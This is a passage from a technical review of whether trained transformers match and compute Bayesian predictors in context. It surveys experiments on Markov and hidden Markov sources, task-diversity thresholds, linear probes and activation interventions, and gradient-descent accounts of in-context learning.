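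The two-coin network probably went wrong because its training included no such counts. After 256 tosses of the 0.2 coin, tails lead by 154 on average, with a standard deviation of 13. With the 0.4 coin, they lead by only 51 on average, eight of those standard deviations lower. The uniform prior often produces leads of that size.

### Permuted labels

Feder and Urbanke's main tests use richer sources. One is the product source with a known encoding, in which each of the 64 tokens stands for a pair of independent coordinates. Feder and Urbanke randomly permuted the 64 token labels and kept the permutation fixed throughout the sequence. The network and the Bayesian predictor both still map each label to the pair it stood for in training, but the coordinates in those pairs are no longer independent.

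The Bayesian predictor's regret in a very long sequence can be calculated as follows.

1. Let $(u,v)$ be the pair read from the current token and $(u',v')$ the pair read from the next. The predictor's family contains only products $A(u'\mid u)\,B(v'\mid v)$, and it updates its beliefs about $A$ and $B$ separately, so its forecast is always a product too.
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum. The expected loss of any such forecast is therefore the expected value of $-\log_2 A(u'\mid u)$ plus that of $-\log_2 B(v'\mid v)$, and each part can be minimized separately.
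3. By the argument that makes the posterior predictive optimal, the first part is smallest when $A(u'\mid u)$ equals the actual frequency with which $u'$ follows $u$. Its minimum is $h_1$, the conditional entropy of $u'$ given $u$. The minimum of the other part is $h_2$, the conditional entropy of $v'$ given $v$.
4. The prior does not exclude any such product, so as evidence accumulates the posterior concentrates on the best one.
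5. A predictor that is given the true source has an expected loss of $h$, the conditional entropy of the whole next pair given the whole current pair. Subtracting this gives the limiting regret:

$$R_\infty=h_1+h_2-h.$$

A source with four tokens shows where the loss comes from. Each token has two binary coordinates. The first alternates between 0 and 1, and the second is a fair coin. Any given token can be followed by only two tokens, which are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. If we swap labels so that 00 and 11 are always followed by 01 or 10, and 01 and 10 are always followed by 00 or 11, each coordinate taken alone looks like a fair coin. The best product forecast is then uniform over all four tokens. Its loss is two bits, and $R_\infty$ is one bit.

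For the 64-token source at depth 4, where each row concentrates its probability on a few symbols, the limiting loss is 5.345 bits and the entropy is 3.108 bits, so the regret is 2.237 bits. At depth 1, the regret is 0.966 bits. Because real sequences are finite, Feder and Urbanke also ran the Bayesian predictor on the test sequences. The table compares the predictor's regret after 1,024 tokens with that of a two-layer transformer, and includes the mid-sequence changes discussed below.

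| Test sequences | Bayesian, depth 1 | Transformer, depth 1 | Bayesian, depth 4 | Transformer, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Labels permuted | 1.039 | 1.040 | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new matrix after 256 tokens | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices after 256 tokens | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The transformer passes this test because it predicts as badly as the Bayesian predictor. At depth 4, the limiting forecast is only 0.66 bits better than a uniform forecast over 64 tokens, which has a loss of 6 bits. A simple table of which token follows which would do better in the long run, because its regret would eventually fall to zero. A network that had learned to predict Markov chains in general would therefore have failed to match the Bayesian predictor here. The transformer had instead learned to read tokens as pairs,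 and it kept doing so when this no longer helped.

However, any predictor that learns the two coordinates separately has the same limit, even one that simply counts transitions and ignores the prior. The final regret therefore tests for the pairs but is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. The two-layer transformer did worse at earlier positions, which are a more demanding test. After 32 tokens at depth 4, its regret was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. With four layers, the difference fell to 0.062 bits in both runs.

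### A change in mid-sequence

In another test, Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition matrix of one coordinate, or of both, after 256 tokens. No model in the Bayesian predictor's family includes such a change, so the predictor keeps adding new counts to old ones and adapts slowly. When both matrices are replaced at depth 4, its regret 768 tokens later is still nearly seven times what it would have been without the change.

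The theory also predicts that changing both matrices raises the regret by exactly twice as much as changing one. When the true distribution and the forecast are both products of one distribution per coordinate, the divergence between them is the sum of the divergences for the two coordinates. Let $r_u$ be the regret on a coordinate whose matrix stayed the same and $r_c$ the regret on one whose matrix changed. The total regret is $2r_u$ with no change, $r_u+r_c$ with one and $2r_c$ with two, so each change adds $r_c-r_u$.

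One change raised the transformer's regret by 0.173 bits, so the predicted increase for two changes was 0.345 bits. The measured increase was 0.350 bits. Only the factor of two comes from the theory, since the 0.173 bits was measured on the transformer. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The regrets in the table are stronger evidence, because a predictor could show the doubling and still adapt much faster or slower than the Bayesian predictor.

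### New tokens and the value of order

Some situations occur in the training family but too rarely to affect the average gap much. One is the first appearance of a token. At that point, the Bayesian predictor can still favor popular tokens on the shared-base source, but it assigns every token equal probability on the uniform-base source.

The transformers did the same. On the shared-base source, two eight-layer networks stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor at four depths and three positions. At depth 1, after 64 tokens, one of them had a loss 0.793 bits lower than that of a uniform forecast. On the uniform-base source, a two-layer network's forecasts were almost exactly uniform, with an excess loss of about 0.0005 bits or less.

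Learning that popular tokens stay popular would explain much of this, so Feder and Urbanke added a predictor that uses only the overall token counts. On the uniform-base source, its excess loss was 0.07 to 0.41 bits. On the shared-base source at depth 8, its loss after 64 tokens was 0.211 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, while the transformer's was 0.012 bits above. This comparison uses only 57 sequences, but the difference is several times its standard error.

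The remaining test measures when a predictor does better by using the order of the tokens, for example by raising the probability of a token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer transformers on shared-base sequences. They trained one network in each pair on the sequences in order and the other on sequences with every token after the first shuffled, so the second could learn frequencies but not transitions. The difference between their losses on ordered sequences measures how much the order improves a transformer's predictions. To get the corresponding difference for Bayesian prediction, they compared the full predictor with one that uses only frequencies.

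At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using token order improved the Bayesian predictor's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263. At depth 0 every row is the same, so order carries no information and looking for patterns in it can only make predictions worse. As predicted, considering order hurt both kinds of predictor, but the transformers lost more. After 32 tokens the Bayesian predictor had lost 0.031 bits, and the transformers had lost 0.061 and 0.067.

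### Longer sequences and relabeled states

Agarwal and colleagues trained their transformer on hidden Markov sequences with 20 predictions each, then tested it on longer ones. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits over 20 predictions, 0.0125 over 30 and 0.0288 over 50. The error over 50 predictions is small, well below a multilayer perceptron's 0.40 bits at the same length, but it is about 380 times the transformer's error over 20. Agarwal and colleagues report that the error grows smoothly, without a jump after the 20th prediction. They attribute the growth to accumulated numerical drift and call the result strong evidence of a position-independent recursive algorithm.

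The average errors suggest a more abrupt change than drift, which should build up gradually. If each forecast depends only on earlier tokens, the first 20 positions have the same tiny error in all three tests. Predictions 21 to 30 then have an average error of 0.037 bits, and predictions 31 to 50 about 0.053 bits. The error rises roughly 500-fold just past the training length and grows slowly after that. An exact recursive algorithm also should not drift much, because the hidden state keeps changing at random. As old evidence loses its relevance, early mistakes in the belief fade too.

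The transformer may instead have learned an approximation that is accurate only up to 20 predictions. It has nine layers, so it cannot apply the forward algorithm to 50 symbols with one update per layer. It has to combine several symbols in a layer or ignore the earliest ones, and such a shortcut may work only at lengths seen in training.

Two facts favor Agarwal and colleagues' reading. First, their transformer marks each token's position with a learned vector, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the training length, so a network that relied heavily on them would probably have failed completely on longer sequences. Second, they trained a variant without attention in its top two layers, and its error was only 0.0016 bits over 20 predictions but 0.56 over 30 and 1.79 over 50. The full network clearly learned something that extends much further. But an approximation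 that degrades outside its range fits all these results, while an exact algorithm would not by itself explain the rise in error. The untrained position vectors could be the cause. If they are, training the same network with random starting positions should remove most of the rise.

Agarwal and colleagues also relabeled the hidden states by applying the same permutation to the rows and columns of the transition matrix and to the rows of the emission matrix. This changes only the names of the states, so the uncertainty of the correct belief stays the same. The network's error also stayed the same, which they take as a sign that the network does not rely on particular state numbers.

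Relabeling the states doesn't take the network outside its training distribution, so the test is weaker than it looks. The program draws every row independently from the same symmetric prior, so a relabeled model is as likely to occur in training as the original. A network with a small average error will also have a small error on relabeled models. The test would be more informative if state 1 had always had some special property in training, such as being the most persistent state.

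### Two optimal predictors for one training set

A match can also be ambiguous when training reuses a finite pool of sources, because the optimal predictor for the pool differs from the one for the wider family.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with linear functions of eight variables. They drew $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ once from a normal distribution and generated every training sequence from one of them. The network saw up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. For the wider family, the optimal method is ridge regression. For the pool, it is a weighted average of the stored vectors,

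$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so vectors that fit the examples badly get almost no weight.

With up to about 64 vectors in the pool, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the pool's predictor and did poorly on new functions. As the pool grew, the transformer moved towards ridge regression much faster than the pool's predictor did. To find where the behavior changes, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping the pool fixed. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, more training moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above it, more training moved the transformer closer, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss than the pool's predictor.

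They call this behavior non-Bayesian, which is correct relative to the pool. Relative to the normal distribution the pool was drawn from, the network is close to optimal. The difference is clear on functions halfway between two vectors in the pool. With 32 vectors in the pool, the network did as badly on these functions as the pool's predictor. With 1,024 it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

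The threshold depends on the experimental setup. It roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from about $2^{14}$ at 8 variables to $2^{16}$ at 32. For a smaller, four-layer network it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and did not change when Raventós and colleagues trained the network four times as long. Adding layers or width to this network raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered it for the eight-layer network.

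In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on pools of Markov chains with ten symbols. They found two thresholds in the number of chains, whereas earlier researchers had debated the cause of a single threshold. Below about 94 chains, the networks learned to identify which stored chain had produced the sequence, but never learned to estimate a new chain. Above about 7,000, they learned to estimate new chains and apparently kept doing so. Between the thresholds, they first learned to estimate new chains but later switched to identifying stored ones.

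The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns the general method before it memorizes the pool. The general method takes about the same time to appear regardless of pool size, whereas memorizing takes longer for larger pools. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each. Slowing only the learning of the general method roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Of 64 networks trained with a pool of 94 chains, some learned the general method quickly, and others had not learned it after 50,000 training steps.

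The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity, since the network has to store the chains in its parameters. Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that a network will never memorize. The general method lasted for a time that grew roughly as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains in the pool, which puts the threshold near 7,000. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that the network had memorized, gave about 5,000. Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold by the direction in which further training moves the network, so it probably corresponds to this upper one. That would also explain why it rose when they enlarged their small network.

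*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same changes as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It models a network's forecast as a weighted average of the pool's predictor and the family's predictor. As training proceeds, the weight shifts towards whichever predictor has the lower training loss, but a complexity penalty counts against the pool's predictor, which has to store the pool. The simpler family predictor can therefore have more weight at first and less once enough data has accumulated. With three adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the forecasts of trained transformers almost perfectly in three settings, including under training conditions not used to fit it. It also implies that the time until memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool, which agrees with the delays that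 Gibson and colleagues measured. The experiments on learning speed bear on why the change happens, which the formula does not describe.

Anyone who trains a network on a finite pool therefore has to compare it with both predictors, on sources from the pool and on new ones, at several points in training. A network trained on a few hundred Markov chains could pass every test of general estimation early on and fail the same tests later. The thresholds are much harder to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

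### Simple and complex explanations

When training mixes simple and complex families, the Bayesian predictor favors the simple one until the data contradict it. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains of order 1 and order 3. The networks' forecasts were closest to the order-1 counts on new order-1 sequences and to the order-3 counts on order-3 sequences. They then tested orders that were not in the training data. On order-4 sequences, a network used order-3 counts. The Bayesian predictor would do the same in a long sequence, because order 3 is the closest fit available to it. On order-2 sequences, the network's forecasts didn't follow the order-1 counts, but they didn't clearly match any others either.

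These comparisons use counts rather than the exact Bayesian mixture, so they show that a network ends up with the right family, but not that it weighs the two families correctly along the way. Dalal and colleagues measured the weights. Half of their sequences came from arbitrary bijections of 16 symbols and half from involutions, which pair the symbols off so that if $f(3)=9$ then $f(9)=3$. If the first two pairs are 3→9 and 7→2, the odds of an involution are 1.23 to 1. If the next input is 9, an involution must return 3, whereas an arbitrary bijection could return any of the 14 unused symbols. An output of 3 therefore multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability of an involution from 0.55 to 0.95, while any other output rules out an involution.

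The network's weight on involutions can be read off its forecast in such cases. If $w$ is the weight and $m$ the number of unused outputs, the network should give the output that the involution requires a probability of $p=w+(1-w)/m$, so

$$w=\frac{p-1/m}{1-1/m}.$$

Dalal and colleagues recovered weights from a 2.8-million-parameter transformer. These differed from the exact weights by 0.004 on average, and by 0.003 when the symbols had new arbitrary names in every sequence.

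They repeated the test with involutions against permutations made up of three-symbol cycles. Neither family contains the other, so the network could not succeed by preferring a special case. The average error in the weight was only about 0.001. But a single case like the 9 above is enough to decide between the families, so this version requires less gradual weighing of evidence than the first.

In the rotation task, where half of the functions add a fixed number to every input, Dalal and colleagues also tested the network on sequences in which the first pairs all fitted a rotation but a later pair did not. A random bijection matches a rotation for five pairs only about once in 33,000 draws, so the network saw few long runs of misleading evidence in training. Its uncertainty still jumped in a single step, as the Bayesian predictor's does.

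The ability did not extend to all families. With functions of the form $ax+b$ modulo 17, the same network rarely recognized the simple family, and the weight it gave that family was off by 0.87 on average. Using 25 million parameters made no difference in eight runs. The network handled $cx$ modulo 17 well, with an entropy error of 0.03 bits. Dalal and colleagues suggest that dividing to find $a$ is too deep a computation for the network to learn in training. They note that they did not try longer training or a gradually changing mixture, which had helped with rotations, so the failure applies only to the training recipe they used.

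Both groups also tested language models. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of bits whose labels fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three others, and it followed the first-bit rule on new strings. This shows a preference for a simple rule, but nobody knows the model's prior, so there is no correct strength of preference to compare it with. Dalal and colleagues gave the involution task to five models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' forecasts became more certain as evidence accumulated, but even the lowest average error in the weight, GPT-4o's, was 0.18. Dalal and colleagues caution that they had to estimate the forecasts from a few reported probabilities or 20 samples. The errors are also harder to interpret because the prompt stated only that $f$ was a bijection, not that half of the functions were involutions. A predictor that used only this information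 and treated all bijections as equally likely would have an average error of about 0.5, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

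## Checking the computation inside the model

Changing the test conditions can distinguish two computations only if their forecasts sometimes differ. For a coin of unknown bias, one program could count heads and tails and apply Laplace's rule. Another could store a weight for each of a thousand possible biases, update every weight after each toss and forecast with the weighted average of the biases. Their forecasts would agree to several decimal places. To find out which computation a network has learned, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the input to the forecast.

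Researchers would have to guess which quantities to look for in a language model, but in a solvable problem they have the exact belief state for every sequence and can calculate how the forecast should change if the belief changed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) works this out for hidden Markov models. In the earlier two-state example, states persist with probability 0.9 and emit a 1 with probability 0.8 (A) or 0.3 (B). If an experimenter edits the activations to represent certainty that the next symbol will come from A, the forecast probability of a 1 should become 0.8. If the edit represents certainty that the last symbol came from A, the state may still change before the next symbol, so the forecast should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. An experimenter who expects 0.8 in the second case will mistake a successful edit for a partial failure.

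### Probes, ablations and interventions

Researchers mostly study a transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds its output to. They have three main tools for this.

| Method | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a linear map from activations to a known quantity | The activations contain the quantity in linear form | New sequences, shuffled targets, and simpler quantities that might explain the fit |
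| Ablation | Deletes the output of one part, or replaces it with an average | The network needs that part | Ablations of comparable parts |
| Activation intervention | Changes the activations to represent a different belief | The network uses the quantity at that point | Edits towards an unrelated belief, and the exact forecast that the edit should produce |

A probe is the researcher's own small model, so it can find information that the network never uses. An ablation shows that a part matters but not what it computes. It also gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

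Interventions are the most direct test of whether a network uses the information it represents, but they can mislead. An edit may push activations to values that never occur naturally, triggering pathways the network does not normally use. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the network may use the information but undo the edit. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the belief was changed in early layers of pretrained language models, later layers seemed to erase the change and restore the original forecast.

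### The Mess3 process and its fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers in its residual stream, on a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

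Before the first token, the optimal predictor gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A changes them to 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013, whereas a B changes them to 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. Each set of three probabilities, called a belief, sums to one, so it is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy shifted towards one corner. The next token does the same to the copies, so the beliefs that sequences can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

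For every possible input of up to ten tokens, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations $a$ after the last layer and the exact belief $b$. They then used least squares to fit a linear map with a constant,

$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

where $W$ turns 64 numbers into three. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Several controls show that the map did not create the pattern by itself. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the target was still the same fractal, but the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

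However, Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. Balcells and colleagues point out that each is a linear function of the other. With these settings, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A. If a linear probe can recover one, a linear probe can also recover the other, and the network has to compute the next-token probabilities anyway.

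Shai and colleagues' second process separates beliefs from next-token forecasts. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The probe failed when given any one layer's activations but succeeded when given all the layers' activations together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true beliefs well ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and those between next-token forecasts much less well (0.31).

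This is good evidence that the network keeps information that becomes relevant only later, but weaker evidence about geometry. The probe reads 64 numbers from each of four layers, which gives it 256 dimensions, and a linear map can send 36 well-separated clusters in general position to any 36 targets. The probe could therefore succeed even if the network only distinguished the 36 cases.

Good prediction also does not require a model to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights that Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts this second process perfectly without doing so. The linear representations in trained networks are therefore a finding about training and do not follow from the theory of optimal prediction. Shai and colleagues also state that they did not test whether their network uses the beliefs.

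### What later work confirmed and limited

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran that test on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Ordinary least squares recovered the beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the forecast. Ridge regression recovered the beliefs with 42 times the error, but when Emneby and colleagues used its directions to set a new belief, the forecast moved almost to where it should, with a squared error of 0.002 instead of 0.214.

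The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations (the directions in which they vary independently), the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance along the direction}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. Least squares has $\lambda=0$, so a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network, a direction along which the activations varied by about a billionth held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

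Testing on new sequences did not expose the problem, because the least-squares probe still decoded beliefs about eleven times as accurately as the ridge probe. To choose the penalty, Emneby and colleagues had to compare how well about a dozen probes steered the network. Balcells and colleagues instead fitted the map from beliefs to activations, which estimates how the activations normally change when the belief does.

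So the network does use directions that carry the belief. But Emneby and colleagues edited the activations after the last layer, where the network only has to convert them into a forecast, so their result cannot show that earlier layers use the belief to compute later beliefs. And since this is Mess3, the edit changed the next-token probabilities as much as the belief.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested a process with more structure, in which two simulated agents respond to each other's outputs. Their transformers represented the belief about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. Tracking two three-state components separately takes four numbers, instead of the eight needed for an arbitrary joint belief. When they inserted a belief from another sequence into one agent's part, the forecast moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian forecast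 for the new combination. Inserting a mixture of the old and new beliefs gave an intermediate forecast. On some processes, however, they could not steer the networks effectively.

A probe can also decode the hidden state well from a network that has learned little about how that state changes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text from a language model steered through eight hidden states. It compared a model that had learned how one state constrains the next with a control model that had seen the states just as often but had not learned this. The probe's $R^2$ was apparently only about 0.08 lower on the control model. Decoding still works there because a state's own tokens reveal it once it has lasted a while.

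### The right belief by another route

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer reaches the Mess3 beliefs. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, and each update depends on the result of the last. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it processes all the earlier tokens at once. What it can do is add up a separate correction for each token:

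$$\text{sum after attention}=\Pr(S)+\sum_{s}\big[\Pr(S\mid z_s)-\Pr(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the current state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability $x$, the correction from a token is multiplied by $1-3x$ at each further step. The attention weights in the trained network followed this pattern closely.

With Shai and colleagues' settings, the sum after an A followed by a B is 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145 for the three states, which cannot be a belief because a probability cannot be negative. The correct beliefs are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052, and the feed-forward layer then changes the sum to nearly these values. Activations after attention formed a different fractal, which the formula predicted well when states emitted their own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range.

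The theory also predicts that one attention head should not be enough when $x$ is above 1/3, which a Bayesian account alone would not predict. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so successive corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a network with one head predicted worse when $x$ was above 1/3, and that adding a second head fixed the problem.

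Some networks may predict well without computing anything like a belief. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* examines a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state hidden Markov model. Its attention focused on a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost equaled those of the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols. Extending the window beyond about six symbols made little difference. A short window can do nearly as well as the forward algorithm because old symbols lose their relevance.

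### Inside the wind-tunnel transformers

Agarwal and colleagues propose that their transformers work in three stages. The first layer represents the possible hypotheses, middle layers eliminate those that conflict with the evidence, and late layers refine the degree of certainty. Part of their evidence concerns attention heads, which compare a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each available position, called a key, to compute how relevant each position is. The head then uses these relevance scores to average another set of vectors, called values.

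| Finding in the bijection network | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one first-layer head does far more damage than deleting any other head | Causal | Does not show what the head computes |
| Deleting any layer raises the error more than tenfold | Causal | Later layers then receive unfamiliar inputs |
| Keys for different inputs are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) | Correlational | So are random vectors |
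| Queries in deeper layers match fewer keys | Correlational | Many computations could produce this |
| Attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by uncertainty | Correlational | Uncertainty is tied to position |

The causal findings show that the network depends on all its layers, and on one early head in particular, but not that this head sets up a space of hypotheses. The evidence for that interpretation comes mostly from the keys.

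Agarwal and colleagues report that the average absolute cosine between keys is 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the average for random vectors in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.058 for $d = 192$, so the keys would be only slightly closer to orthogonal than random vectors. In the hidden Markov network, which is 256 numbers wide, the reported average is 0.061 and the random average would be 0.050, so its keys would be further from orthogonal than random vectors. The reported averages would be well below random if they were measured within single heads, which have 32 dimensions and a random average of 0.141, but Agarwal and colleagues give the dimension as 192.

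The curve has a different problem, because a network that only tracked its position in the sequence could also produce it. If no input repeats, the uncertainty depends only on the position, so a curve ordered by one is also ordered by the other. Repeated inputs would help separate the two, since they make the answer certain at any position. A more direct test would be to move an activation along the curve and check whether the forecast spreads over the corresponding number of outputs.

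Agarwal and colleagues also fitted probes for uncertainty before and after each part of the network, and concluded that the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. This evidence is correlational too, and the caption of their plot describes first negative and then positive values as an improvement. They trained the variant without late attention separately, so its failure on long sequences shows what a network learns without those layers, but not what the layers do in the original network.

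### Counting evidence for a common cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traces a belief through much smaller networks and tests it with interventions. The sequences consist of groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a parent variable, plus or minus, and the other two give the values of its children. The parent is equally likely to be plus or minus, and each child matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each context has its own six tokens, and the tokens within each group appear in shuffled order.

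When the children come first, the network has to infer the cause from its effects. If each child matches the parent with probability 0.8, this is the two-coin problem, with the parent as the coin and the children as tosses. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities), a second child that agrees with the first doubles the evidence, and two children that disagree cancel out.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each, using 15 starting points for each of three choices of held-out context. They never trained a network to predict the parent after both children in its held-out context, so it had to apply what it had learned in the other two contexts. The networks did this fairly well. Their error in the held-out context was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline.

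In each network, only one attention layer was useful, and its weights depended on position rather than on the tokens. It roughly averaged the vectors of the tokens so far. The average of two plus children is the same as one plus child, so after attention the evidence had only three levels: positive, negative and zero.

The doubling came mostly from the last normalization step, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Part of each token's vector identifies which of the three variables it belongs to. These parts sum to zero across the variables, so the average of any two is minus half the third. This makes the vector shorter after two children than after one, and dividing by a smaller size amplifies the evidence. If the identifying parts had equal lengths and made up the whole vector, the amplification would be exactly twofold, as Bayes' rule requires. In the held-out context, the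 vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the networks' predictions were not confident enough after two children that agreed.

For the main intervention, Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of evidence to the vector after attention and recorded the forecasts for both the parent and the remaining child. Bayes' rule ties these together. If $P$ is the probability of a plus parent and $p$ the probability that a child matches it, the child should be plus with probability

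$$pP+(1-p)(1-P).$$

The same average gives the forecast for the next toss in the two-coin problem. The networks' forecasts followed this relation over the tested range, most closely when $p$ was 0.9. This supports the claim that the networks use a belief about the parent, and it is better evidence than a shift in one forecast, because a single edit had to change two forecasts by matching amounts. But the counting method relies on each group having three variables, and it might not extend to a parent with ten children.

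### AlgZoo and full understanding

Tracing one quantity through a network is much easier than explaining everything the network does. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest on which they have spent substantial effort is a recurrent network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units that reads ten numbers, and they have failed to fully understand it.

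Hilton sets an unusually strict standard for explaining a network. An explanation must estimate how well the network performs from its structure, rather than from running it on examples. Knowing only that there are ten possible answers would give an estimate of 10% accuracy, which is very crude. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as one from testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Hilton writes that achieving this for the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough. Full understanding is harder still, because it requires an explanation that leaves no more unexplained surprise, measured in bits, than the amount of optimization used to select the network.

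The common-cause networks are over nine times as large as the one that remains unexplained. Mohammadpour and Franke still made progress because they asked a narrower question and knew which quantity to look for. But they trace the weaker amplification in the held-out context to many small misalignments between parts of the network. To meet Hilton's standard, an explanation would have to predict the combined effect of these misalignments.

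### Three meanings of "performs Bayesian inference"

The weakest meaning is that the network's outputs match those of the Bayesian predictor. Agarwal and colleagues define their claim this way. Their measurements support the claim for typical sequences of the training length, but their three-stage account of the mechanism goes further than their evidence.

A stronger meaning is that the network also computes the same intermediate quantities and uses them. Probes alone cannot establish this. The best support comes from the intervention experiments on interacting agents and common causes. The match is still partial, because after attention the common-cause networks hold only the sign of the evidence, and they recover its strength at the end.

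The strongest meaning is that the network runs the same algorithm, updating its belief by Bayes' rule after each token. The one-layer Mess3 networks don't do this, although they end up with nearly the right beliefs. The difference matters for predicting where a network will fail. A single attention head doesn't work as well when $x$ is above 1/3, while recursive updating does, and only the computation the network actually performs explains why the head falls short.

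## Three small-model claims tested in language models

Small or artificial experiments helped establish three accounts of in-context learning: that it is gradient descent, that induction heads drive it, and that it is Bayesian inference. Researchers have since tested all three in models trained on text. None has carried over in its original form, and the reasons differ.

### Gradient descent in a forward pass

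Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves every parameter a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. In-context learning changes no parameters, but *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single attention layer can compute the result of one such step.

Suppose the input contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a linear function, and a learner fits $y=Wx$ to them, starting from $W=0$. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

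$$W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top,\qquad\text{so the prediction for a new input } x \text{ is}\qquad \hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The second formula describes an attention head. The head scores the relevance of each example by $x_i\cdot x$ and adds up the outputs $y_i$ weighted by those scores. It differs from ordinary attention only in skipping the softmax, the operation that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one.

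Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which come from $y=2x$, and the learning rate is 0.2. The layer's prediction for an input of 3 is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, halfway to the right answer of 6. The layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from the stored output, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. Each layer performs one step, so a second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and adds 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

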